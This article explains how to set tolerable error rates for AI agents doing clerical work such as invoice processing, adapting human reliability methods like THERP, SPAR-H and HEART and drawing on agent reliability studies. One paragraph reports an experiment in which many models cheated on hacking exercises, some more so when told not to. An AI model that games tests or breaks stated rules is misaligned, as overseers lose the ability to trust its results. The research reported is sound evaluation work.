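# Setting acceptable error rates for AI agents in clerical and analytic work

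## What counts as an error and how errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as email, a ledger or a database. Organisations give agents clerical and analytic work, such as entering supplier invoices in the books, answering customers and compiling figures for a report. Agents make mistakes at this work, as people do, so an organisation that hands over a task has to set an acceptable error rate, a number for how many mistakes it will tolerate.

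For decades, engineers have used human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods that break a task into steps and estimate how likely a person is to fail at each and how likely someone is to catch the mistake. This makes HRA a candidate for setting limits on agents. However, its figures describe people, and knowing how often a worker fails is not enough to decide how often failure is tolerable.

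The use of AI agents is growing, but they are less common in clerical work than in software and IT. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an article on the same survey, 9% of respondents reported scaled agents in service operations and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. An Anthropic study of millions of interactions, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, had a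 similar result. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through the company's public interface, while customer service, business intelligence and finance accounted for at most a few percentage points each.

Accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, looks further along if one counts AI of every kind. O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, reported that 67% of finance teams use AI there. CPA Practice Advisor's *Gartner Survey Shows Finance AI Adoption Remains Steady in 2025* gives 37%, counting only finance departments that already used AI. Eight months of growth probably cannot explain a gap that wide, so the two surveys presumably measured somewhat different things.

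### One invoice, eight steps

An invented company makes the counting concrete; all its figures are illustrative. The company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and an agent takes each of them through eight steps:

1. Receive the invoice from a mailbox.
2. Read its fields. There are ten: supplier name, invoice number, invoice date, due date, purchase order number, net amount, tax, total, bank account and a memo line describing the goods.
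3. Identify the supplier in the company's own records.
4. Match the invoice to the purchase order, the document with which the company ordered the goods.
5. Code the cost to an account in the ledger, such as repairs or office supplies.
6. Post the entry to the ledger.
7. Schedule the payment.
8. File the invoice.

The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. An opportunity for error is the unit over which errors are counted, such as a field, a step, an invoice or a conversation. If the vendor describes the agent as "99% accurate", the company knows that the error rate is 1% but not what the unit is, and an error in 1% of fields is very different from an error in 1% of invoices.

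| What the 1% refers to | Opportunities in a month | Errors in a month | Invoices with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 956 |
| Steps | 80,000 | 800 | about 773 |
| Invoices | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Months | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one field has no bearing on the others. If each field is right with probability 0.99, all ten are right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the remaining 9.6% of invoices contain at least one wrong field. The same calculation with eight steps gives 7.7%. The independence assumption is often poor. If the errors all fell on badly scanned invoices, with every field wrong, the same 1,000 wrong fields would affect only 100 invoices.

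The bottom row describes an agent that makes no mistakes in 99 months out of 100, which is about one bad month every eight years. To do that, it can get only about one invoice in a million wrong. No invoice software vendor means this by "99% accurate", but a finance director who hears "99%" and pictures a clean month is in effect assuming it.

The choice of unit can also make an agent look more accurate. Suppose this one makes 400 mistakes a month, all when coding costs to accounts. That is an error in 4% of coding steps and 4% of invoices, but in only 0.5% of all 80,000 steps, most of which, such as receiving and filing, rarely go wrong. All three figures are correct, but the 0.5% is nearly useless to a company worried about its accounts, and a vendor could lower it further by splitting the easy steps into smaller ones.

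### Wrong by what standard

An error is a result or action that differs from the correct one, so someone has to define what is correct. This is easy for the invoice total, which either matches the ledger or doesn't. Coding the expense is harder, because two competent accountants may put the same standing desk under different categories, such as furniture and office equipment. Unless the company has a written rule, an "error" at step 5 may be just a disagreement.

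Formal tests can also have faulty standards. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents on τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records such as airline bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found faults in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that did the right thing on one of those tasks could still have been marked as failing. A company that measures its agent against last year's ledger runs the same risk, because the clerks who kept the ledger also made mistakes.

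Doing nothing can be an error, as when the agent skips an invoice and the supplier goes unpaid. But if the purchase order is missing and the company's rule is to refer such cases to a clerk, referring the invoice is correct. The company should count referrals because they take the clerk's time, but separately from errors. Counting them as errors gives whoever tunes the agent a reason to make it guess.

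### Errors, failed tasks, catches and harm

People often use "error rate" for several different quantities. Suppose an agent processing an invoice misreads one digit of the supplier's bank account number at step 2. At step 3 it compares the number with the supplier's record, finds a mismatch, rereads the page and corrects the number. The agent made an error, but the task succeeded because the right supplier received the right amount. A test that checks only the final state of the ledger will not count this error.

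If the agent does not notice and schedules the payment to the wrong account, the task has failed. This counts as one failed task whether the agent made one error or five, which is why the number of failed invoices rarely matches the number of errors. A task can also fail without any error by the agent. If the company's record of the supplier is out of date, the agent may carry out all eight steps correctly and still send the money to an account that the supplier has closed.

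Recovery is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. For example, a clerk reviewing a payment run may notice an unfamiliar account and stop the transfer. The error is not recovered if a reviewer flags the payment but approves it anyway, or if an auditor finds the problem months after the transfer.

A mistaken payment does harm if nobody stops it before the money leaves. Many uncaught errors do no harm. A memo line with "stationary" for "stationery" can sit in the ledger for ten years without anyone losing money. In analytic work, an error can do harm without involving a payment, as when a board or an outside reader relies on a wrong growth figure.

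The error rate that affects an organisation is the residual error rate, the rate that remains after all checks. Suppose the agent gets 800 of 80,000 steps wrong in a month, as in the second row of the table, and the company's checks find and correct 600 of those errors. The agent's own error rate is 1% per step, but 200 errors remain, so the residual error rate is 0.25% per step. A better agent that got only 400 steps wrong, with checks that caught half, would leave the same 200. The residual rate therefore depends on both the agent and its checks, and a company that changes either one has to measure it again.

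This is also why the same agent may be fine in one job and unfit for another. A person who reviews each output before it takes effect can catch some of the mistakes, but when the agent acts alone, they go straight into the ledger or the bank. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should therefore rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Most firms still seem to use AI as an assistant. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 66% of the firms that used AI relied on it solely to augment tasks. Finance departments have adopted generative AI quickly but have been far more cautious about letting it act on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces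 Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026).

### What one average hides

Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. For example, a misspelt memo line might cost the company $2 (four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour), while a payment to the wrong account might cost it $5,000.

Two agents can have the same residual error rate even though one's errors cost far more. Suppose each leaves 200 errors a month after all checks, a rate of 0.25% per step. The first agent's errors are all misspelt memo lines, which cost $400 in total. The second agent's are 190 misspelt memo lines and ten payments to the wrong account, which cost $50,380. The rate can also improve with little benefit to the company. If the vendor halves the second agent's memo-line errors, the residual rate falls to about 0.13%, but the company saves only $190 a month.

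Rabanser and colleagues object that agents are usually tested with a single success rate, which lumps harmless formatting errors together with deleted files. They instead borrow from classical risk analysis, which defines risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. They identify the tasks in which the agent broke a rule, for example by charging the wrong amount, and weight each task by the severity of its worst breach (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high). The risk is the average weight of these tasks multiplied by their share of all tasks, and the safety score is one minus the risk.

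This is an improvement on a bare success rate, but the weights are too close together to set a limit in an accounts department. The scale counts forty minor breaches the same as ten serious ones, while in the invoice company forty memo-line errors cost $80 and ten stray payments cost $50,000. No fixed set of three weights will suit every kind of work, and for clerical work it makes more sense to use actual costs where a company can estimate them. Their other precaution suits clerical work better. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time.

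### Why the limit is not zero

A limit of zero errors does not work for people or machines, even for payments to the wrong account, though zero is fine as a goal.

People misread digits, mix up suppliers with similar names and lose their place when interrupted, even after training. Conventional software can add a column of figures correctly every time, but an agent has to interpret smudged scans and vague descriptions, and it will misread some of them. A language model may also act differently when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. They attributed any remaining variation to factors such as hardware rounding and server load.

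Even if an agent's error rate were zero, the company could not prove it. An agent that gets one invoice in 100,000 wrong has about a 90% chance of processing a month's 10,000 invoices without a mistake, so the company can learn very little about errors that rare from one such month.

Each added check also costs money. The surest way to eliminate an agent's errors is to have it refer every invoice to a clerk, but then the agent does no work. If a second clerk spent one minute on the memo line of every invoice, the company would pay $5,000 a month to prevent at most $400 worth of misspellings. Spending that minute confirming the bank account instead could save ten times what it cost, if it caught all ten stray payments.

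Even safety-critical industries set limits above zero. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic failures, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one per billion flight hours. Like that target, an accounts department's limit needs a kind of failure, a unit of exposure and a number. A tolerable error rate is the highest residual error rate, for a stated kind of error and a stated unit, that the responsible organisation accepts. The invoice company will need a strict limit on payments to the wrong account, measured per invoice after all checks, and a much looser one on errors in memo lines.

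## How human reliability analysis estimates the chance of an error

Human reliability analysis began in nuclear weapons work. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the first formal method in the field. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, recounts that Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting data on people's mistakes, mostly to make weapons assembly more reliable, and had adapted THERP to nuclear power plants by 1975. The final version, Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, came out in 1983 and includes the tables that analysts use to look up error probabilities.

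Power plants needed such numbers because engineers estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of everything involved, such as pumps and valves. If an operator has to open a valve by hand, the calculation also needs the probability that the operator fails to do so. Serious emergencies are rare, so there was little data on how people behave in them. Analysts borrowed figures from other settings and filled the gaps with expert judgement. More than forty years after the handbook, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

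### The common procedure

Boring cites a 2009 review that counted 39 methods. Most of those that produce a number follow roughly the same procedure:

1. List the steps of the task and the ways a person could fail at each.
2. Give each step a nominal probability, the method's starting value for that type of task.
3. Adjust it for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error, such as time pressure or poor instructions.
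4. Allow for recovery, since the person or a colleague may catch the mistake in time.
5. Combine the steps into a probability for the whole task.

The third step produces the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined step under stated conditions. According to Boring, these probabilities run from 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, and nominal values for skilled actions are around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

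A human error probability is a predicted error rate, so it needs a unit like any other error rate. But Boring notes that there is no agreed standard for how finely to break up a task, which makes it hard to compare results from different methods. One analyst might treat "enter the invoice" as a single step, and another might treat each field as a step. The methods also differ in how many conditions they include, from only one (the available time) to as many as 50.

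### THERP: event trees and tables

An analyst using THERP draws the task as an event tree. Each step is a fork with one branch for success and one for failure, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the chance that the task fails.

Suppose the invoice company still has clerks who process invoices by hand, following a written procedure with the same eight steps. For a written list of up to ten items, the THERP handbook gives a probability of 0.003 that a person who doesn't tick items off as they go will skip a particular item. It gives this estimate an error factor of 3, which means the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times it, or 0.001 to 0.009.

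Suppose the clerks are overloaded at the end of the month. In the handbook, a heavy workload doubles the error probability for experienced people doing step-by-step work, so the chance of skipping the purchase order match rises to 0.006. If we assume that a later reconciliation catches nine in ten of these omissions, the probability that a clerk skips the match and the reconciliation misses it is 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or about six invoices in a month of 10,000.

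If skipping the supplier check is equally likely and equally hard to catch, the chance that at least one of the two omissions occurs and goes uncaught is about 0.0012, or 12 invoices a month. The company could also use the tree to estimate the effect of a remedy. The handbook's value for skipping a step on a short list that people tick off properly is 0.001, so a tick-box beside each step would cut the 12 invoices to four.

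Multiplying by 0.1 assumes that the reconciliation is as likely to catch this omission as any other. If the clerk who skipped the match also does the reconciliation, the same habit may cause both failures. Swain used the term "dependence" for the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, and THERP includes formulas that raise the second probability to allow for it.

THERP works well for this example because skipping an item on a list is much the same in an office as in a control room. The handbook is less useful for the company's harder steps. Its tables mostly cover plant tasks, such as reading meters, operating switches and following procedures, and have no entry for deciding whether a standing desk is furniture or office equipment.

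### SPAR-H: two starting values and eight conditions

Looking up every small action in a handbook takes a long time. The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), which Gertman and colleagues published in 2005 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is a simplified descendant of THERP. It has only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is going on or what to do) and 0.001 for action (carrying it out).

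The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including the design of screens and controls), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. For available time, Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis* lists multipliers of 10 if the time is barely adequate, 1 if it is normal, 0.1 if there is extra time and 0.01 if there is far more than enough. If the time is inadequate, the analyst assumes that the person will fail.

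Coding a cost to an account is closer to diagnosis than to action, so the starting value is 0.01. If the clerk has barely enough time, a multiplier of 10 raises this to 0.1. If the clerk is also new to the job, the diagnosis multiplier is another 10, and the result is 1, or certain failure. If the company's coding rules are also poor, a multiplier of 5 raises the result to 5, which is impossible for a probability.

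SPAR-H has a correction for this, which the analyst applies when three or more conditions are adverse:

HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the nominal probability and F is the product of all the multipliers. For the new clerk with poor rules and too little time, F is 10 × 10 × 5 = 500, and the formula gives 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83. The formula multiplies the odds of an error rather than its probability, so the result can't exceed 1 however large F becomes. In this example, the nominal probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.83.

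The correction makes sense, but the threshold for using it can lower the estimate when conditions get worse. With two adverse conditions, the clerk had an estimated error probability of 1. Adding a third, bad coding rules, triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.83. Applying the correction in both cases would give about 0.50 for two conditions and 0.83 for three, which is at least the right order. An office manager using SPAR-H would do better to apply the formula every time.

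The NRC has since developed a more detailed method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA). An analyst using it separately assesses how people detect information, understand a situation, make a decision, carry out an action and coordinate with other teams, and estimates the chance that they run out of time. For an invoice, this would separate misreading the total from choosing the wrong account, which have different causes and remedies. An earlier NRC method in the same family covered only trained control-room crews. The NRC has also compiled tables of human error data for the family, including data on the combined effect of several conditions, which SPAR-H estimates by multiplying their separate effects.

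### HEART: a clerk keying an invoice

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985, is easier to use on office work because it describes tasks in general terms. The analyst chooses one of nine generic types of task, each with a nominal probability of error. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces tables in which these probabilities range from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for responding correctly to a system that has automated supervision.

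HEART's performance-shaping factors are 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier. The multiplier is the most that the condition can raise the chance of error, for example 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 11 for a shortage of time to detect and correct mistakes. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates a factor for each condition:

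factor = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

The factor ranges from 1, which has no effect, when the proportion is 0, to the full multiplier when the proportion is 1. The human error probability is the nominal probability multiplied by all the factors. Unlike in SPAR-H, the conditions can only raise this probability, so a good working environment cannot bring it below the nominal value.

A clerk at the invoice company keys supplier invoices into the ledger. The closest generic task type is E, a routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs relatively little skill, with a nominal error probability of 0.02. Nobody checks most of the clerk's entries, so the analyst selects "little or no independent checking or testing of output", which has a multiplier of 3. Because there is an occasional review, the analyst puts the proportion of the full effect at 0.5. The factor is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1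 = 2, and the human error probability is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04.

If the task is keying one invoice, a HEART estimate of 0.04 means about 400 invoices with an error in a month of 10,000. Measured error rates for keying are often well under 1%, but those are usually per field or per keystroke, while the HEART figure is for the whole task. If an invoice has ten fields and errors in them are independent, a 4% chance of at least one error is about 0.4% per field, which is in line with the measured rates. If the analyst had defined the task as keying a single field, the same 0.04 would mean that about a third of all invoices contained an error.

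The first estimate is therefore plausible and the second is not, but the HEART calculation doesn't show this. It gives 0.04 either way, and the analyst has to compare that with real data to find out which unit makes sense. That figure already includes a doubling for weak checking, so a company that later subtracts the errors caught by the occasional review will count the review twice.

### How much depends on the analyst

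The choice of task type matters more than the arithmetic. The table shows how the estimate for the same clerk changes with judgements a reasonable analyst might make. In all five cases, the task is one invoice.

| Judgement | Calculation | Chance of an error | Invoices with an error in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type E, weak checking at half effect | 0.02 × 2 | 0.04 | 400 |
| Type E, weak checking at full effect | 0.02 × 3 | 0.06 | 600 |
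| Type E, weak checking and interruptions, each at half effect | 0.02 × 2 × 2.5 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Type D (fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention), weak checking at half effect | 0.09 × 2 | 0.18 | 1,800 |
| Type G (completely familiar, done to the highest standards), weak checking at half effect | 0.0004 × 2 | 0.0008 | 8 |

People do choose Type G for clerical tasks, though it may seem a poor fit for invoices. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, mention an earlier hospital study whose participants chose it for recording abnormal blood results, although these participants thought the description didn't quite fit.

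Their own study had the same difficulty. Eight experienced nurses used HEART to estimate the chance of an error in giving a newborn an intravenous drug, with either look-alike or redesigned labels. Some nurses wanted type C, a complex task with a nominal probability of 0.16. The group settled on type G, for which the researchers used a nominal probability of 0.002, five times the value in Aghaei and colleagues' table. The nurses then chose four conditions: too little time, little checking, distraction, and a mismatch between how users and designers think. With the look-alike labels, the factors multiplied to 664, giving a human error probability of 1.33. The researchers cut this to 1, which means that an experienced nurse would get the drug wrong every time.

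The redesigned labels brought the estimate down to 0.51. When the researchers described the label problem with a different HEART condition, inconsistent displays, the estimates were 0.57 for the old labels and 0.32 for the new ones. The estimates depended heavily on which of the two similar conditions the researchers used, but the new labels had the lower estimate under both. This gives some support for using HEART to compare two ways of doing a job, though the difference came from the nurses' ratings of the labels, and the researchers did not measure actual errors.

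HEART multiplies the effects of different conditions as if they were unrelated. *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) works through a standard HEART example in which an inexperienced operator has to isolate part of a plant. The nominal probability of error is 0.003, and five conditions raise it ninetyfold to 0.27. Two of the five are low morale and a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. Both seem to come from the threat that the plant will close, so multiplying them probably counts that threat twice. Adhikari and colleagues list this assumption of independence among HEART's weaknesses. They also object that outsiders cannot fully review the data behind the multipliers, because Williams never released all of them.

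Bell and Williams (2016) later reviewed the evidence for the multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. From some 25,000 papers, they selected the 180 that had usable error data, at least ten participants per condition and participants representative of working people. They left 32 of the 38 multipliers unchanged, including the multiplier of 3 for little checking, and revised the other six. They also added two conditions, time of day and the distraction in the table above, which has a multiplier of up to 4.

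This is a serious effort, but Bell and Williams often kept an original value only because they found nothing to contradict it. Some of the evidence is very thin. They raised the multiplier for having an unnecessary extra person present from 1.03 to 1.2 largely because of one study, in which people were more likely to fail a driving test with another candidate in the car. They are more confident about which conditions matter, and which matter more, than about the size of each effect.

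### How well the methods predict

In the best-known test of these methods, from the 1990s, Barry Kirwan, a British specialist in human reliability, asked 30 practising analysts to estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which the true values were known. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear fuel industry. According to Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues' summary, the estimates of 23 analysts correlated significantly with the true values. Precision, measured as the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, averaged 72% and ranged from 60% to 87%. The highest figure for HEART was about 77%.

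The analysts could usually tell an error-prone task from a reliable one, and an estimate within a factor of ten is useful to a reactor designer who needs to know whether an operator fails once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. It is much less useful to the invoice company. If the 0.04 estimate is within a factor of ten of the true rate, the clerk gets between 0.4% and 40% of invoices wrong, or between 40 and 4,000 a month. In Kirwan's test, more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

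Two later projects compared predictions with the behaviour of real operating crews. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported on the pilot phase of the International HRA Empirical Study, which used a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams of analysts from several countries, using different methods, predicted how likely crews were to fail at specific actions in simulated accidents, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Fourteen crews then ran the scenarios. The NRC published the study's overall lessons in 2014. A US follow-up, published in 2016, used four crews from an American plant and had more than one team apply each method, to separate differences between methods from differences between analysts.

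Both studies found that estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more between teams. In the US study, this happened even between teams using the same method. Much of the disagreement came from the first stage of the analysis, where teams had different ideas of what the crews would have to do and what they would find difficult, so better multipliers would not have fixed it.

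The two studies provide less evidence about accuracy than Kirwan's did, and they don't give a comparable share of estimates within a factor of ten, because they had too few crews. If none of 14 crews fails at an action, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), and with four crews it could be as high as 53%. Zero failures would therefore be consistent with an estimate of either 0.01 or 0.1. Bell and Williams cite the international study as evidence that HEART's assessments broadly correlate with known data, which is fair, but individual estimates could still have large errors.

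The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), written for the oil, gas and power industries, is similarly cautious. It warns that without data from the specific setting, a human error probability can only be a best estimate, and that the analysis is often most useful for understanding the task. For the invoice company, that means finding out which steps clerks skip and why, and whether a tick-box or a clearer coding rule would help.

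The company can also measure its clerks' error rate directly. Reactor engineers estimate error probabilities because they can't wait for enough accidents to count, but the company processes 10,000 invoices a month and could check a sample of 1,000 against the originals in a few days. If its clerks get 4% of invoices wrong, it should find about 40 bad ones, and if they get 0.4% wrong, about four.

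## Which parts of the method carry over from people to AI agents

HRA specialists who write about AI mostly ask how reliable its human supervisors are, for example whether a control-room operator will notice bad advice from an AI system. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) warns that people who rarely have to step in may gradually stop doing so, and that analysts could easily be too optimistic about them. It adds that once people leave the decision altogether, there are no human actions left to assess. By that reasoning, conventional HRA has nothing to analyse when an agent processes invoices on its own.

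Skogstad and colleagues suggest several ways of fitting AI into the existing methods. SPAR-H already counts software under ergonomics, so an analyst could rate an AI system there, or under complexity or training. But the methods' values predate these systems, and they think conventional HRA would ideally have new task types and conditions designed for AI, though they don't propose any. They also consider treating AI as a member of the team, if people ever come to see it as more like a person than a piece of software. In 2024 they thought this sounded like science fiction, but an agent with its own queue of invoices is close to being a team member in this sense.

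*AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, extends SHERPA, a method for predicting errors step by step, to work that people and AI share. The analyst lists the AI's steps alongside the human ones, and the possible failures include invented facts and miscalculations. But the new performance-shaping factors mostly concern the supervisors, such as whether they understand what the AI is doing and how often they have to intervene.

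Other researchers use language models as tools for studying human error. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write an IDHEAS-ECA analysis, which two experts in the method then reviewed. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao and Tong (2026) use several language-model agents to simulate human teams.

Little work applies HRA to the agent itself. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using failure rates, mean time between failures and HRA for AI systems, but demonstrates the idea on status data from platforms such as OpenAI's, which show whether a service is running, not whether an agent makes mistakes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows categories of human error, such as failing to notice or understand something, without assuming that agents think like people.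 These categories help investigators after an incident but don't produce probabilities.

Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) are HRA specialists, but their framework for nuclear power, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, relies on verification, validation and benchmarking and doesn't estimate error probabilities for language models. None of these works gives a nominal probability or a multiplier for an agent, so an organisation that wants to use HRA on one has to consider each part of the method separately.

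### Task breakdown and severity

Breaking a task into steps works for an agent as well as for a clerk, because the steps come from the job. Whoever processes an invoice has to match it to a purchase order. The severity of an error carries over for the same reason. A payment to the wrong account costs the company the same whether a clerk or an agent sent it.

Boring and colleagues recommend analysing the task before building anything, since evaluation cannot make up for a poorly understood workflow. The analysis should cover what people really do. Human Reliability gives an example from intensive care, where nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving urgent drugs without a prescription because no doctor was available. A system built from the rules alone might have blocked them. At the invoice company, the clerks might know that one supplier always puts the purchase order number in the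 memo line, although no procedure mentions it.

Each step should be defined by its result, because an agent may not take the steps in a fixed order. A THERP event tree suits a clerk who follows a written list from top to bottom. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of actions each time they repeated a task, but varied the order. An invoice agent might look up the purchase order before identifying the supplier on one run and afterwards on the next. Either way, the company can check whether the ledger entry has the right purchase order number.

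The list of ways to fail at each step needs some additions for agents. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into ten types. Some, such as ignoring an instruction, are also familiar in people. Others, such as repeating a step in a loop or stopping before the task is finished, are rarer in an office. For example, an invoice agent that stops after posting the entry leaves the supplier unpaid.

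The arithmetic for recovery and for combining steps also carries over, as long as the probabilities describe the agent and its checks.

### Nominal probabilities

The nominal probabilities do not carry over. HEART's 0.02 for a routine, highly practised task is the rate at which people slip when working from habit. THERP's 0.003 for skipping an item on a short list reflects lapses of human attention. An agent may skip an item for a different reason, such as the instruction being far back in its input. Its rate could be higher or lower than 0.003, and we can't tell which from the handbook.

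The order of difficulty can also differ between people and AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues used a benchmark called GAIA, whose questions require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of them right, but the benchmark's designers chose them because they were hard for AI systems. An analyst who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have badly underestimated the agents' error rate on these questions.

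The obvious replacement is the agent's own failure rate on the same step, measured under ordinary conditions. Rabanser and colleagues caution that classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that agents in general have none of these. For example, an agent that might receive any request and visit any website has no fixed mix of tasks to average over. This objection is much weaker for a single clerical job. The invoice company has last year's 120,000 invoices and a fixed list of accounts, and it can define what counts as an error.

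### Conditions that affect an agent

Fatigue and stress are performance-shaping factors for people but not for AI agents. If the agent starts each invoice afresh, the last one of the month is no harder than the first. But if it works through a batch in one long session, the earlier invoices stay in its input and may affect how it handles the later ones.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) takes a standard list of twelve causes of human error and proposes a counterpart for each in agents. For example, the counterpart of fatigue is having to handle more context than the agent can process, and that of distraction is material in the input that leads the agent to neglect a policy. These analogies are a good source of things to test, but the paper gives no data on the size of the effects, and an error-rate multiplier for tired people can't substitute for measurements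 on agents.

For the invoice agent, four conditions seem worth testing:

| Condition for a clerk | Counterpart for the agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Wording of the request | Give the same instructions in five different phrasings |
| Software that freezes | Tool faults | Make the ledger time out or return errors on some calls |
| A redesigned form | Changed data formats | Rename fields, or write "4 March 2026" instead of "2026-03-04" |
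| Fatigue | Long inputs | Put the invoice at the end of a long email thread |

HEART's multipliers come from a table, but a company can measure an agent's by running the same tasks with and without the condition:

multiplier = failure rate with the condition / failure rate without it

Suppose the company takes 1,000 past invoices whose correct accounts it knows, and the agent codes 40 of them wrongly, or 4%. The company then puts each invoice at the end of a long email thread, and the agent codes 100 wrongly, or 10%. The multiplier for long threads is 10% ÷ 4% = 2.5. If one invoice in ten arrives in such a thread, the overall error rate for coding is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%.

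Multipliers estimated from small tests are very uncertain. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for this multiplier is about 1.8 to 3.6. If each run had covered only 100 invoices, with 4 errors in one and 10 in the other, the interval would be 0.8 to 7.7, and the company couldn't tell whether long threads increase errors at all.

The company can also test conditions in combination by running the invoices under both and counting the failures. If an unclear request doubles the failure rate and a long thread multiplies it by 2.5, HEART's multiplication rule would give a fivefold increase for both together, and the test shows whether that is right. This is harder with people, because a clerk who coded the same 1,000 invoices four times would start to remember them.

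*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind for the security company Dreadnode, in which 22 models attempted the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, multiplied the rate of cheating by roughly 0.26. But four models cheated more when told not to. A multiplier measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even about whether cheating rises or falls.

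### Robustness and consistency in tests

Rabanser and colleagues varied the wording, the tools and the data formats on a larger scale. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions, and scored them on twelve reliability metrics. The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026, so the study doesn't include the newest flagships.

The researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into 20% of tool calls. They also renamed fields and changed the tools' date and time formats. The robustness score for each condition is the agent's accuracy under that condition divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1.

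Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most models, which scored close to 1.0 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA. Paraphrasing mattered more. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different web search. Invoice processing has fixed tools and few valid actions, so it is probably more like τ-bench than GAIA.

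The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate implies. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent receives an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

The robustness score is also a ratio of accuracies, whereas a multiplier is a ratio of failure rates. If a new date format lowers an agent's accuracy from 99% to 97%, its score is 0.98 even though its failures have tripled. An agent that falls from 60% to 57% gets a lower score, 0.95, though its failures have risen by less than a tenth. An agent accurate enough to handle payments can therefore have a score near 1.0 and a large multiplier.

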